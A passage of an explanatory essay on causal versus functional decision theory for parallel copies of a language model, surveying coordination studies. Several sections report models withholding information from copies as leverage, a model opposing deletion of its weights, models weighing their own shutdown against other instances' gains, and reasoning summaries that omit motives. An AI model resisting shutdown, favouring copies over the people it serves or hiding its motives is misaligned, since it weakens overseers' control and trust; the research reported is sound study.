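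Spohn admits a weak point in his account, which is that people usually hear of Newcomb's problem after the predictor has acted, so the account requires their decision to have existed already. He suggests that deliberation sometimes reveals a commitment that was already there, much as people believe, before anyone asks, that there are no polar bears in Africa. This is more plausible for a language model than for a person, because training fixes the weights before any session begins, although a disposition in the weights is not yet a decision that a particular session can make.

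Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* extends the argument to the prisoner's dilemma. *Dependency Equilibria*, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, explains that players' states of mind can influence each other before they choose. For example, two criminals with a long career together may still expect to decide alike after the police put them in separate cells. Their earlier interaction is a common cause of both choices, though neither choice causes the other.

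A *dependency equilibrium* is a pattern of linked beliefs in which each player does as well as it can, given what each of its possible acts would indicate about the others. In the donation game, suppose a player is sure that its partner will cooperate if the player does, and thinks the partner would cooperate with probability *y* if the player defected. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting when *b* - *c* ≥ *yb*. With *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, this means *y* can be at most one half. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but mutual cooperation is better for both players.

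A strict causal theorist can accept the history but reject this calculation, because the calculation estimates the partner's move differently depending on the player's own act. Spohn and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium builds on evidential decision theory, but they maintain that the linked beliefs have a causal explanation.

### Copies that run side by side

Parallel sessions of one model usually don't simulate each other; each receives a prompt and computes its own answer. A session may be unsure whether it is A or B, but if it is A, defecting raises A's score by 1 without affecting B's move, and the same is true with the names reversed. So defecting raises the session's expected score by 1, whatever odds it gives to being A or B. In the simulation example, the agent could causally affect B's move from one of its possible positions, and it wanted the same player to do well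 in both positions. Parallel sessions that care only about their own scores meet neither condition. If both cared about their combined score, CDT would recommend cooperation even if each knew which session it was.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives this kind of case as a reason to reject CDT. In his version, a deterministic AI system and its copy are in identical rooms far apart. Each can send the other $1 million or take $1,000 for itself. Whatever one writes on its whiteboard, the other writes too, even if they try to differ. Carlsmith thinks it would be absurd to take the $1,000. He also denies that uncertainty about which copy one is can save CDT, because a copy may be unsure who it is and still care only about itself.

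Carlsmith also objects to the simulation argument in Newcomb's problem. A simulation that expects the predictor to shut it down may not care what the real agent wins, and the real agent, if it follows CDT, wants both boxes. An agent unsure which of the two it is would therefore take both. In other cases, an agent knows which copy it is because one wears a blue hat and the other a red one, or because someone has changed one copy's values, yet the copies' choices might remain closely linked. A predictor could also rely on an agent's genes or on observing similar agents, without running a simulation that the agent might be.

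The reply about motives is convincing where designers control the motives. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a designer will often care only about real outcomes and can instruct an AI system to do the same, even when it is inside a simulation. But an instruction to serve the real A does not apply to B, which is an ordinary session with its own score to maximise.

Cooper and colleagues' suggestion about functional identity is one reply to the cases without simulations. If B thinks about what A will do, its reasoning may contain something that works like A, and A could wonder whether it is that part of B. But this matters only if B's move depends on what it concludes about A. If B follows CDT in a one-round game, it defects whatever it predicts, so the imagined A inside it would cause nothing by cooperating. If the prompt also includes "you are player A", A has to give weight to being part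 of B even though its own evidence seems to exclude that. A defender can insist on this belief, but it is at least as controversial as the FDT calculation it was meant to replace.

Choosing a policy instead of a single act doesn't give an agent causal influence over its twin either. MacDermott and colleagues show this with *mechanised causal graphs*, in which each variable has a second variable, its mechanism, that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of an agent's act is its policy. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the way the predictor makes predictions, so a version of CDT that chooses policies without taking observations into account takes one box, even when both boxes are transparent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, however, the same version defects, because physically changing one copy's policy doesn't change the twin's.

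Cooper and colleagues describe a similar limit in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor examined the agent's DNA at birth. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, however soon after birth the agent makes its plan. For copies of a model, the end of training corresponds to the birth. A policy that a session adopts after training can't change the weights that the other session is already running on.

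Spohn's argument faces the same difficulty. When two sessions start separately and each decides after reading its prompt, there are two decisions, and the weights cause both. This resembles Eells's graph, in which Spohn agrees that a causal theorist should take both boxes. A defender could treat the two decisions as one, but intervening on that one decision would be very close to FDT's intervention on a shared function. MacDermott and colleagues note that Spohn's theory resembles a version of FDT that takes observations into account.

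Copies can satisfy Spohn's condition if the decision comes before the copying. Suppose a session writes in its context that it will cooperate in its next game, and the operator then starts two sessions from that context and has them play each other. The written decision is a physical cause of both moves. If the original session cares about what its successors earn and expects them to follow the note, CDT recommends writing "cooperate", which earns each successor 1 instead of 0. Once the sessions have separated, each could still gain 1 by ignoring the note while the other followed it, so their cooperation depends on neither reconsidering the decision.

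## The view that shared weights bind copies only loosely

The arguments for functional decision theory (FDT) are strongest for exact copies, whose match probability *s* is 1. Real agents may have a much lower *s*. If *s* is below *c/b* and no causal channel connects two instances, an FDT agent defects, and so does an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT). On this view, the two theories will often agree about copies of a model, but both will recommend defection unless contact between the copies creates a reason to cooperate.

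### Two approximations of one theory

Sylvester Kollin, in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, argues that FDT agents would fail to cooperate even with agents much like themselves. Kollin describes the ideal theory as a vast table that lists the right act for every situation. Real agents cannot compute the whole table, so they estimate payoffs from samples or rely on rules of thumb. Two agents will rarely do this in exactly the same way, so they compute different functions. Each function depends on the ideal theory but not on the other agent's function.

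An FDT agent sets the output of the function it actually computes, which is its own approximation. This does not change the other agent's move, so defecting saves *c* and loses nothing. The agent could allow for some chance, *s*, that both use the same approximation. Kollin thinks this chance is too small to matter, because there are so many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference makes two functions distinct.

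An evidential version of the theory gives a different answer. Here the agent treats its own output as evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about what the other agent will do. Suppose each approximation gives the ideal act 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, and the agent initially thinks the ideal theory equally likely to recommend either act. If its own output is "cooperate", the other agent cooperates with probability 0.82. If its output is "defect", the probability is 0.18. The difference of 0.64 exceeds the threshold of 0.5 for b = 2 and c = 1, so the evidential agent cooperates. With approximations that are right only 80 percent of the time, the difference is 0.36 and it defects. (An agent that already knew what the ideal theory recommends would learn nothing about the other from its own output.)

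Kollin considers several ways to rescue FDT. One is that both agents follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, including the prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in harder ones. Kollin replies that the agents would have to draw the line between simple and hard problems in the same place, since two functions that give different outputs for even one input are different functions. Few important decisions are simple enough for agents to follow the theory exactly anyway.

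This reply is weaker than it looks because it treats the whole table as one function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's calculator example, a single sum links the two displays, and the link would survive if one calculator made mistakes in long division. A reader commenting under Kollin's post argues more broadly that the functions in such a graph are practical tools for working out what follows from a decision, and that agents with different concerns may draw them differently. An agent could then treat two nearly identical programs as one. It would still need to decide when two programs are similar enough, and FDT has no general method for that.

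The agents might also settle on an obvious shared method of approximation. Kollin answers that the method would have to be implausibly precise, and that an agent with more computing power would have to give up accuracy to match a weaker one. Alternatively, agents might start with a few simple principles and get closer to the ideal theory as they grow more capable. Kollin concedes that two such agents could be so weakly correlated that even the evidential version defects, but does not think this helps FDT.

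In the last proposal, each agent acts as if it were running the ideal theory, knowing that the other agent is trying to follow the same theory. Each would then seem to have partial control over the other. Kollin thinks the plan defeats itself because an agent that imagines itself to be ideal expects the other to imagine the same and therefore to cooperate whatever happens. Both agents then see a chance to defect unnoticed.

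Kollin accepts that FDT recommends cooperation between perfect copies, but objects to Soares and Levinstein's claim that a twin running "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm would be enough. Kollin says that anyone who wants a theory that reliably recommends cooperation with similar opponents should prefer the evidential version, but doesn't say that this version is objectively better.

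### The same weights with different inputs

The first step of Kollin's argument doesn't apply to two instances of a language model, because they use identical weights instead of approximating a theory in two ways. But each instance applies those weights to its own context and does its own random sampling.

Random sampling matters less than the match rate suggests if it happens after the decision. Suppose both sessions run the same computation to select a move, and sampling then reverses that move 20 percent of the time, independently in each session. The sessions make the same move only 68 percent of the time, while a guaranteed match rate would have to exceed 75 percent to favor cooperating. But if the computation selects "cooperate" instead of "defect", each session's chance of cooperating rises from 20 to 80 percent. The agent gives up 0.6 more on average and receives 1.2 more, so an FDT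 agent still selects "cooperate".

Sampling weakens the link between copies' choices more when it happens earlier, while a model is still reasoning in writing. After one different word, the reasoning in two sessions may turn to different considerations, and the final choices then come from the same weights applied to different texts.

Sessions can reach similar answers even when the wording differs. *Ask Again* (2026) compared repeated queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that fewer than 0.1 percent of pairs of answers matched word for word. But the lists in those answers had an average similarity of about 0.95 for ChatGPT and about 0.69 for Gemini, on a scale where 1 means identical.

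Even a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable token, does not guarantee identical sessions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process different users' requests together in batches. A change in the batch can change how the hardware does the arithmetic, which can slightly alter the model's scores for each token. In a test of the model Qwen3-8B, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch. The output matched the solo run in three of the batches, but in a batch of eight identical prompts it diverged at token 58.

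Such effects matter mainly for close decisions. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they were negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Two sessions of a model that strongly favours cooperation will therefore nearly always agree, but a model that is almost undecided may cooperate in one and defect in the other.

Different inputs cause more mismatch. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, the share of distinct outputs was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.09 for Llama 3.1 8B when the prompt stayed the same. Slightly altering the prompt raised these shares to 0.57 and 0.27. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that models answered fewer benchmark questions consistently as the number of paraphrases per question grew.

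*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports evidence of a closer link between copies. Across 42 models, responses to paraphrases of a prompt were nearly as similar in meaning as responses to the same prompt; the similarity scores differed by only 0.04. This is compatible with the earlier findings, because two answers can discuss the same things in similar terms and still end in opposite choices. Paraphrases also test only small changes to a prompt. Two sessions working on different tasks may have instructions that differ in substance, and in Pal and colleagues' experiment, adding one sentence was enough to change GPT-4o's policy.

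In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between choices directly. They gave 12 open-ended requests, such as naming any city in the world, to 16 models, 50 times each under three sets of incentives.

| Incentive | Two instances of one model agree | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 14% |
| Reward for matching | 72% | 31% |
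| Reward for differing | 27% | 4% |

Without an incentive, agreement ranged from 28 percent for the smallest DeepSeek model to 92 percent for Gemma 3 27B. Raising the temperature or giving the instances different personas lowered agreement. When Ballestero and colleagues added an instruction to think thoroughly to the version without incentives, average agreement fell from 57 to 45 percent among the models they could retest. This drop is consistent with longer reasoning giving sessions more opportunity to diverge.

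Like other match rates, these percentages are not estimates of *s*. Without an incentive, pairs drawn from all the models agreed 36 percent of the time, even though most pairs were of different models, so popular answers probably explain part of the agreement between copies.

Copies can also have trouble taking different roles. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), copies of 13 models played one-round games without communication. Copies often did well when both gained by choosing the same action, but several of the smaller models came close to the worst possible joint result when both gained by choosing different actions. Copies are too similar for this second kind of game. Two sessions with identical inputs and no randomness can't take different roles, and if they randomise evenly between two actions, they will still choose the same one half the time.

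Labels can solve this if each session knows about both roles. Kollin notes that two ideal FDT agents in different positions can still cooperate if each chooses a policy for both positions, such as "if I am player 1, cooperate; if I am player 2, cooperate". Both agents then face the same choice of policy. A session whose prompt describes only its own part of a job can't reason this way. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that agents with different prompts, roles or partial views of a task may face many equally good actions and succeed only if they converge on the same one.

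### How contact changes the match

A message gives the receiver an input that the sender did not have. Sending one can therefore raise the causal response *k* while lowering *s*, so the total dependence *t* = *k* + (1 - *k*)*s* can rise or fall.

Suppose two sessions with nearly identical prompts have *s* = 0.7 and no contact, so *t* is 0.7. The operator then lets the first session send its move to the second with an explanation. The explanation changes the second session's context so much that *s* drops to 0.3. What happens next depends on how often the second session copies the move it reads. With b = 2 and c = 1, the results are:

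| Contact | k | s | t | CDT agent | FDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | defects | cooperates |
| Receiver seldom copies | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.44 | defects | defects |
| Receiver copies just over half the time | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.685 | cooperates | cooperates |
| Receiver usually copies | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.79 | cooperates | cooperates |

In the second row, contact ends the FDT agent's cooperation without giving the CDT agent enough reason to start. In the last row, contact more than makes up for the lost similarity. If *s* falls from *s*₀ to *s*₁, total dependence rises only when

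$$k > \frac{s_0 - s_1}{1 - s_1}$$

which is about 0.57 here. The third row falls just short of this, so the instances are less closely linked overall than they were before. The theories nevertheless now agree on cooperation, because more of the remaining link is causal.

Contact between sessions does not necessarily make their contexts less alike. An operator can put the whole exchange in both contexts, changing only the labels that show who wrote what. Sessions that start with different instructions may become more similar if they receive a common briefing. If the briefing raises *s* from 0.3 to 0.6 and neither session can influence the other, an FDT agent switches from defection to cooperation while a CDT agent still defects, so the theories disagree where they had agreed before.

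A sender may also predict how the receiver will respond to its message, as the first mover did in the sequential game. This gives an FDT receiver a reason to cooperate that *s* leaves out, since *s* covers only the case where both sessions run the same computation.

### Learning that another agent is similar

An agent can also revise its estimate of *s* as it gathers evidence. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study *embedded Bayesian agents*, which predict their own actions as well as everything they will observe. Each of an agent's hypotheses, called a universe, describes the agent and its surroundings together, including any other agents. The agent can therefore give extra weight to universes in which another agent resembles it, for example because both are instances of the same base model.

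Suppose the agent has seen the history *h* and is considering the move *a*. Its forecast of the other agent's move is

$$P(\text{other's move} \mid h, a) = \sum_{\lambda} w(\lambda \mid h, a)\, P_{\lambda}(\text{other's move} \mid h)$$

where λ runs over the possible universes and *w* is the agent's probability for each. Within any one universe, the agent's present move has no effect on the other's. The move *a* matters only as evidence about which universe the agent is in. This is evidential decision theory, and Meulemans and colleagues set FDT aside because it is hard to formalise for long sequences of decisions.

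The paper defines a *subjective embedded equilibrium* by two conditions. Each agent's policy must be best given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what each of its possible moves would indicate about the others. Those beliefs must also give the right probabilities for what actually happens. The definition builds on Spohn's dependency equilibria. It allows mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once, provided each agent believes that the other will cooperate if and only if it does. Both then cooperate, and the outcome doesn't contradict their beliefs.

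Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents in an infinitely repeated game come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, with probability arbitrarily near 1. The proof assumes that every agent sees all past moves, knows its own payoffs and computes its best policy exactly. Each agent must also give some minimum weight to the true description of how all the agents behave, including itself, and must not rule out any possible sequence of moves. If the agents also share the same predictive model, their behaviour approaches an *embedded equilibrium*, in which they make the same predictions about what would follow if one of them did something it never does.

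In the paper's main example, two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma equivalent to the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. They care only about the current round, so future rewards give them no reason to cooperate. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from a range of possible policies. The agents are in fact identical and deterministic, so they always make the same move. Each matching move is evidence that the other agent is a copy, even when both defect.

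Let *m* be the probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. After a history of mutual defection, the agent's probability that it faces a copy is

$$s = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m}$$

This estimate plays the same role as *s* in the one-shot model, and the agent cooperates once it exceeds 0.5. Suppose α is 0.1, 5 percent of possible policies defect forever against a defector, and half of the others that are still defecting switch to cooperation in each round. The estimate of *s* then rises from 0.10 to 0.17, 0.28, 0.40 and, after four rounds, just over 0.50. Both agents therefore defect four times and cooperate from the fifth round on. A CDT agent that cared only about the current round would never cooperate, however sure it became that it was facing a copy.

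The history raises *s* here because both agents see the same record, so interacting does not make their inputs diverge. But if the initial probability α is below about 0.048 in this example, the estimate of *s* never reaches 0.5 and both agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues defend a high α on grounds of simplicity, since a universe with two identical agents has a description roughly half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. For two sessions of one model, a description would need to include the weights only once, but both prompts. Simplicity therefore supports the belief that the sessions are similar, but not that they will choose alike.

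Random sampling causes another difficulty because the copy hypothesis in the example does not allow for noise. A single round in which the moves differed would rule it out. Agents based on language models would need hypotheses under which similar agents sometimes disagree, and each matching move would then be weaker evidence.

The equilibrium also becomes much less informative when agents must learn their payoffs from experience. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, because the agents' beliefs about acts they never try can be anything. An agent convinced that cooperating would be disastrous never cooperates, so it never learns that the belief is wrong.

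## Whether the copies have separate interests

So far each instance has maximized only its own payoff, but copies of one model need not do this. An operator who runs ten copies on a project usually wants all of them to serve the project. A copy that does so has no reason to avoid losing 1 if that would make another copy lose 2.

Yudkowsky (2008) argues in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* that the usual story of two arrested criminals hides this condition, because most people care a little about a partner and not only about the length of their own sentence. Yudkowsky's version pits humanity against a machine that wants only paperclips. Both need a substance that can cure a fatal disease or be made into paperclips. If both cooperate, 2 billion people live and the machine gains 2 paperclips. If both defect, 1 billion people live and the machine gains 1 paperclip. If only one side defects, it gets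 3 and the other gets nothing. Each payoff is 1 more than in the running example. Few people would give up a billion lives so that the machine could have two more paperclips.

Copies can have separate interests without being selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that when members of a group rationally pursue goals of any kind individually, they may all have less success than if they had not. Two sessions negotiating for different clients can be in this position even if neither wants anything for itself.

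Copies with the same weights can have different goals. If an operator tells two sessions to maximise "your own score", the same words give them different goals. Training can also affect what a model counts as itself. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, a model that had learned to use "I" for its parameters opposed deleting them, but approved of deletion when the same parameters would continue elsewhere. It treated any single instance as dispensable and favoured having more instances, although its training data expressed no such preference.

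### How much concern is enough

Suppose an instance values each point that the other receives at *w* points of its own. In the one-shot game with causal response *k*, cooperating changes its own expected payoff by -*c* + *kb*. The other instance receives *b* and becomes more likely, by *k*, to pay *c*, so its expected payoff changes by *b* - *kc*. A CDT agent therefore cooperates when

$$-c + kb + w(b - kc) > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad k > \frac{c - wb}{b - wc}$$

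An FDT agent uses the same condition with the total dependence *t* in place of *k*. Concern in effect turns the game into another donation game, in which cooperating costs *c* - *wb* and gives the other player *b* - *wc*. With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *w* = 0.25, the cost is 0.5 and the benefit is 1.75.

| Weight w on the other's payoff | k (for CDT) or t (for FDT) must exceed, when b = 2, c = 1 | The same when b = 10, c = 1 |
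|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1 | 1 |
| -0.5 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | no link needed |
| 0.5 | 0 | no link needed |

When *w* is above *c/b*, the CDT and FDT agents both cooperate, even without any link between instances. Below *c/b*, the theories can disagree. For example, if *w* = 0.25 and two instances have no contact but a match probability of 0.4, the FDT agent cooperates and the CDT agent defects.

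A negative weight describes rivals, such as two sessions competing to have their answer chosen. Exact copies that follow FDT cooperate at any *w* above -1, because moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is worth (1 + *w*)(*b* - *c*) to each. At -1, each counts the other's gain as an equal loss, so even exact copies have no reason to cooperate.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked which payoffs would put people who care about each other in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. Between selfish players, a lone defector gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If each player cares half as much about the other as about themselves, the defector must get 10 and the victim must lose 5. If they care equally about both, no payoffs can create the dilemma, because both players rank every outcome the same way.

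An instance can care about the other instance without its choice depending on what the other does. Suppose the second mover in the sequential game puts weight w = 0.6 on the other instance's payoff. Giving the other instance 2 is worth 1.2 to it, more than the 1 it gives up, so it cooperates even after a defection. A selfish first mover that knows this will defect under either theory, and gets 2 while the second mover loses 1.

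### Dividing the work

Copies with exactly the same goal can still fail to coordinate. Suppose two copies must take different tasks, and their prompts give them no way to distinguish themselves. If each tosses a fair coin to choose, they take different tasks only half the time, as in the one-round games described earlier. No other shared rule does better, because if each picks the first task with probability *p*, they succeed with probability 2*p*(1 - *p*), which is highest when *p* = 1/2.

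When two copies must divide two tasks without communicating, an FDT agent tosses a coin because that is the best rule for both copies to share. A CDT agent that expects its copy to toss a coin can't do better than tossing one too. The common cause of their choices is a disadvantage under both theories, because two agents with different habits might have chosen different tasks without trying. A causal channel between the copies helps under both theories. If one copy writes that it is taking the first task, the other takes the second, and they always succeed. The second copy needs no promise of reward, because both copies have the same goal.

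More copies make the problem worse. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that when *N* agents choose independently among *K* tasks using the same probabilities, the chance that all choose differently is at most

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\left(1-\frac{2}{K}\right)\cdots\left(1-\frac{N-1}{K}\right)$$

If five copies each choose one of five tasks at random, the chance that they all choose different tasks is about 4 percent. Two copies facing eight tasks can choose different ones in the first step with probability 7/8, but their chance of finishing all eight in four steps without ever choosing the same task is at most about 27 percent.

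*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) explains why the two theories can agree on the coin toss. In one example, two identical self-driving taxis earn 2 if one drives people home and the other drives people to work, but only 1 if both make the same trip. If each taxi tosses a coin to choose its trip, they earn 1.5 on average. More generally, the paper proves that if all players receive the same payoff and no small change to their shared strategy would raise that payoff, no player can gain by deviating alone. So a CDT agent that expects its copies to follow the best shared strategy has no reason to deviate from it.

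CDT and FDT can disagree even when the copies' interests are identical. In a game from *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a discussion of updateless decision theory (a close relative of FDT), two people in separate rooms each press one of two buttons. They win $100 each if both press the first button, $200 each if both press the second, and nothing if they press different ones. A CDT agent that expects its copy to press the first button presses it too, because switching alone would win it nothing. Two FDT copies that know they share a decision function press the second.

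An operator can help by giving the copies roles, but a label may not be enough. Yuan and colleagues had pairs of agents running on the same model, Qwen3.5, divide eight targets between them. In one scenario at temperature zero, agents called "Leader" and "Follower" completed no episodes, because the names did not establish which targets each should take. Asking each agent to predict the other's choice raised the success rate, but the predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time when the agents had to choose different targets, compared with over 90 percent when they had to choose the same one. The researchers then told each agent to plan a division of the whole job using information both could see, and to take the part that matched its role. Across tasks that required splitting up, meeting or both, this method succeeded in 99.6 percent of episodes, compared with 71.1 percent for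 prediction.

Messages can fail too if all the copies write at once. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested models on the dining philosophers problem, in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If everyone takes the left fork first, nobody can eat. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash got stuck in 90 percent of games without messages and in 87 percent with one round of simultaneous messages, but in none of 20 games with three rounds. Agents that chose at random got stuck in 13 percent of games. A written rule telling even-numbered agents to reach right first and odd-numbered agents to reach left first also brought Gemini's failures to zero, without messages.

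Copies may also overestimate how well they understand each other. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can switch a light on or off as a free signal, or pay 5 to let the partner see the animal. GPT-5.2 paid in about 75 percent of cases. When told that its partner was an identical instance, it paid in only about 5 percent, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. The light then carries no information, so the pair earns 0 on average if the partner guesses, whereas paying would have earned them a certain 5.

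Newer models do much better when they can test their plans. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write game-playing programs that would work with partners written in separate sessions. The models could run each program against itself and revise it, but could not see the other sessions' work. In one version of the card game Yokai, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 7.5 with the partners they were developed with and 7.3 with partners from other sessions. Claude Fable 5.1's scored 7.0 with both. Some of the programs took complementary roles or formed conventions during play, so earlier models' failures are not a fixed limit on what copies can do.

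### Withholding help that costs nothing

Telling copies to pursue a common goal does not guarantee that they will act on it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten agents, all running on the same model, tasks that required information held by the others. They told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Sending information carried no penalty and the sender kept the information, so *c* in the donation game was 0. Even a selfish CDT agent loses nothing by helping in such a case, and a selfish FDT agent gains if its copies adopt the same policy.

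OpenAI's o3 nevertheless completed only 17 percent as many tasks as a simple program that requested everything it needed and answered every request. The weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79 percent. To find out whether the agents were unable or unwilling to cooperate, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95 percent when the system answered all requests, but 15 percent when the system made them and o3 only had to answer.

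In 39 percent of its private notes, o3 wrote explicitly about withholding information or using it as leverage. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Bargaining like this reduced what the agents achieved, though an agent might do it if it expected to get more in return. A bonus for sharing, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. GPT-5-mini doubled its output when the prompt spelled out the best policy. These models are from 2025, and their results differed too much for the failure to be a general property of copies. But the results show that an operator can't infer a model's *w* from its instructions.

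### What models give up for other instances

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) investigated why models help each other. In their simulated environment, every instance has a balance of credits, worth about $1 each, and pays 10 credits per round for its computing. An instance whose balance falls below zero is shut down and loses its context. The tested model chooses between two packages of work, each specifying what it and another instance will do and earn. The other instance has no part in the choice.

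In the simplest choice, one package gives the other instance 40 credits and the alternative gives the tested model some number of credits. The researchers vary that number until the model is equally likely to choose either package. If this happens at 20 credits, the model values a credit for the other instance at half a credit of its own. This exchange rate equals *w* if the model cares only about credits and expects nothing in return.

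In other choices, one instance may be shut down. A model with 9 credits can earn the 1 more it needs to continue, or earn nothing and be shut down while the other instance receives 10,000. In the reverse case, the other instance has 9 credits, and the model can either take 100 for itself and let the other instance be shut down, or let the other instance earn the 1 credit it needs. In the last set of choices, pay is equal, and the model can give up tasks it prefers so that the other instance gets more of them. GPT Sol 5.6, for example, preferred labelling data to tutoring.

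Perrault and Wilder described the other instance as the model's own "continuation" or as its "fork", in both cases with the same weights and the same context. They also described instances with the same weights but a different context, and models with different weights and context. In some versions the different model had similar goals or similar capabilities, and in one it came from an unknown family and mostly spent its spare resources on video games. In the baseline condition, the other instance would never learn of the choice. The two further conditions and the main comparisons bear on different explanations:

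| What the researchers changed | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| Future partners can see the model's choices | Causal incentives, because helping now may bring help later |
| The model is in a repeated evaluation scored by average credits | Similarity, because copies with a predictable policy of helping each other could all score higher |
| Same or different weights and context | Similarity, but possibly also concern or shared goals |
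| Similar goals | Shared goals, which can make the other instance's success useful to the model |
| "Continuation" or "fork" | Concern for the other, because the facts are the same in both cases |
| Preferred tasks in place of credits | Concern for the other, because an enjoyable task is harder to put to later use |

GPT Sol 5.6 valued credits for a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals as highly as its own, and credits for others less. But it often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 credits, and almost never did so for a fork. Neither CDT nor FDT can account for this difference, since describing the other instance as a continuation or a fork implies the same causal links and shared computation. Perrault and Wilder attribute it to concern that depends on how close the other instance seems. Sol also accepted its continuation's shutdown for 100 credits, as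 if it were maximising the pair's total.

Sol gave other instances more credits and more of their preferred tasks when future partners could see its choices, which suggests that it also responded to causal incentives. Being seen did not make it more willing to accept its own shutdown or to prevent another instance's. GLM 5.3 behaved similarly. It put some value on keeping other instances running whether or not its choices were public, but it was more generous with credits and tasks towards less similar models when its choices were public.

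Claude Fable 5.1 helped nearly everyone in the baseline condition. It valued others' credits as highly as its own, accepted shutdown so that others could continue, and gave up the task mix it preferred. The main exception was the model that played video games, which it was more willing to let the environment shut down. Making its choices public changed little, so Perrault and Wilder conclude that its help mostly did not depend on expected returns. (One result in that condition is very uncertain, because Fable refused to answer 43 of the 48 requests about accepting shutdown for its continuation.)

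The models differed most clearly in the repeated evaluation. Sol and GLM became more selfish, even towards copies, while Fable began to value credits for its continuation or fork above credits for other models. Fable also became more willing to let copies, or a model with similar goals, be shut down in exchange for credits. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as favouring the instances whose behaviour is most like Fable's own. Another possible explanation is that Fable took "model" to mean all instances with its weights, since the prompt defined the reward for "each model" as its average number of credits. In that case, the prompt gave the copies a common goal, and Fable's choices are weak evidence of how it reasons about similarity.

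The baseline is also weak evidence of whether a model follows CDT or FDT, because the other instance never chooses. A purely selfish FDT agent would have a reason to give only if it thought copies elsewhere were making the same choice with the roles reversed.

The distinction between caring about a group and sharing its goals matters outside such tests. Perrault and Wilder cite a real incident in which instances of OpenAI models appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to help others, for reasons that remain disputed. To distinguish the explanations, they suggest checking whether an agent still helps a copy whose reward is opposed to its own. It should if it cares about its group, but it should stop if it was helping because copies share its goals.

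Perrault and Wilder present their results mainly as a demonstration of method. Current models' behaviour changes with the framing of the task, and it is unclear whether fictional credits matter to them as money matters to people. The models may also recognise the test. GLM mentioned in 19 percent of baseline responses that the situation might be artificial, Fable in 4 percent, and Sol almost never. Even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation, the figure for GLM was only 46 percent, so the absence of such a comment is poor evidence that a model hasn't noticed. The models' written reasoning also didn't fully reveal their motives. GLM's full reasoning usually mentioned reputation when public choices made it more generous, but the summaries available for Sol sometimes left out this motive almost entirely.

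## What models do when both links are present

In Perrault and Wilder's tests of generosity, the other instance had no move. Other researchers have had language models play games in which both players choose. Some vary what they tell a model about its similarity to the other player, and others vary how the other player can respond to the model's moves. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) should react only to the possible responses, while one that follows functional decision theory (FDT) should also react to the similarity.

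### A stated degree of similarity

Kundu and colleagues gave nine models a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which each payoff was 1 point higher than in the running example. They asked each model to maximise its own points and told it how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They also told it that both agents were independently pursuing their own points and had the same information. Each model answered ten times at each similarity score.

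When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. As the similarity score rose from 0, six models went from full defection to full cooperation, reaching the latter at scores between 60 and 80 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several steps. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70 percent when the score was 80 percent and fell back to 0 at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

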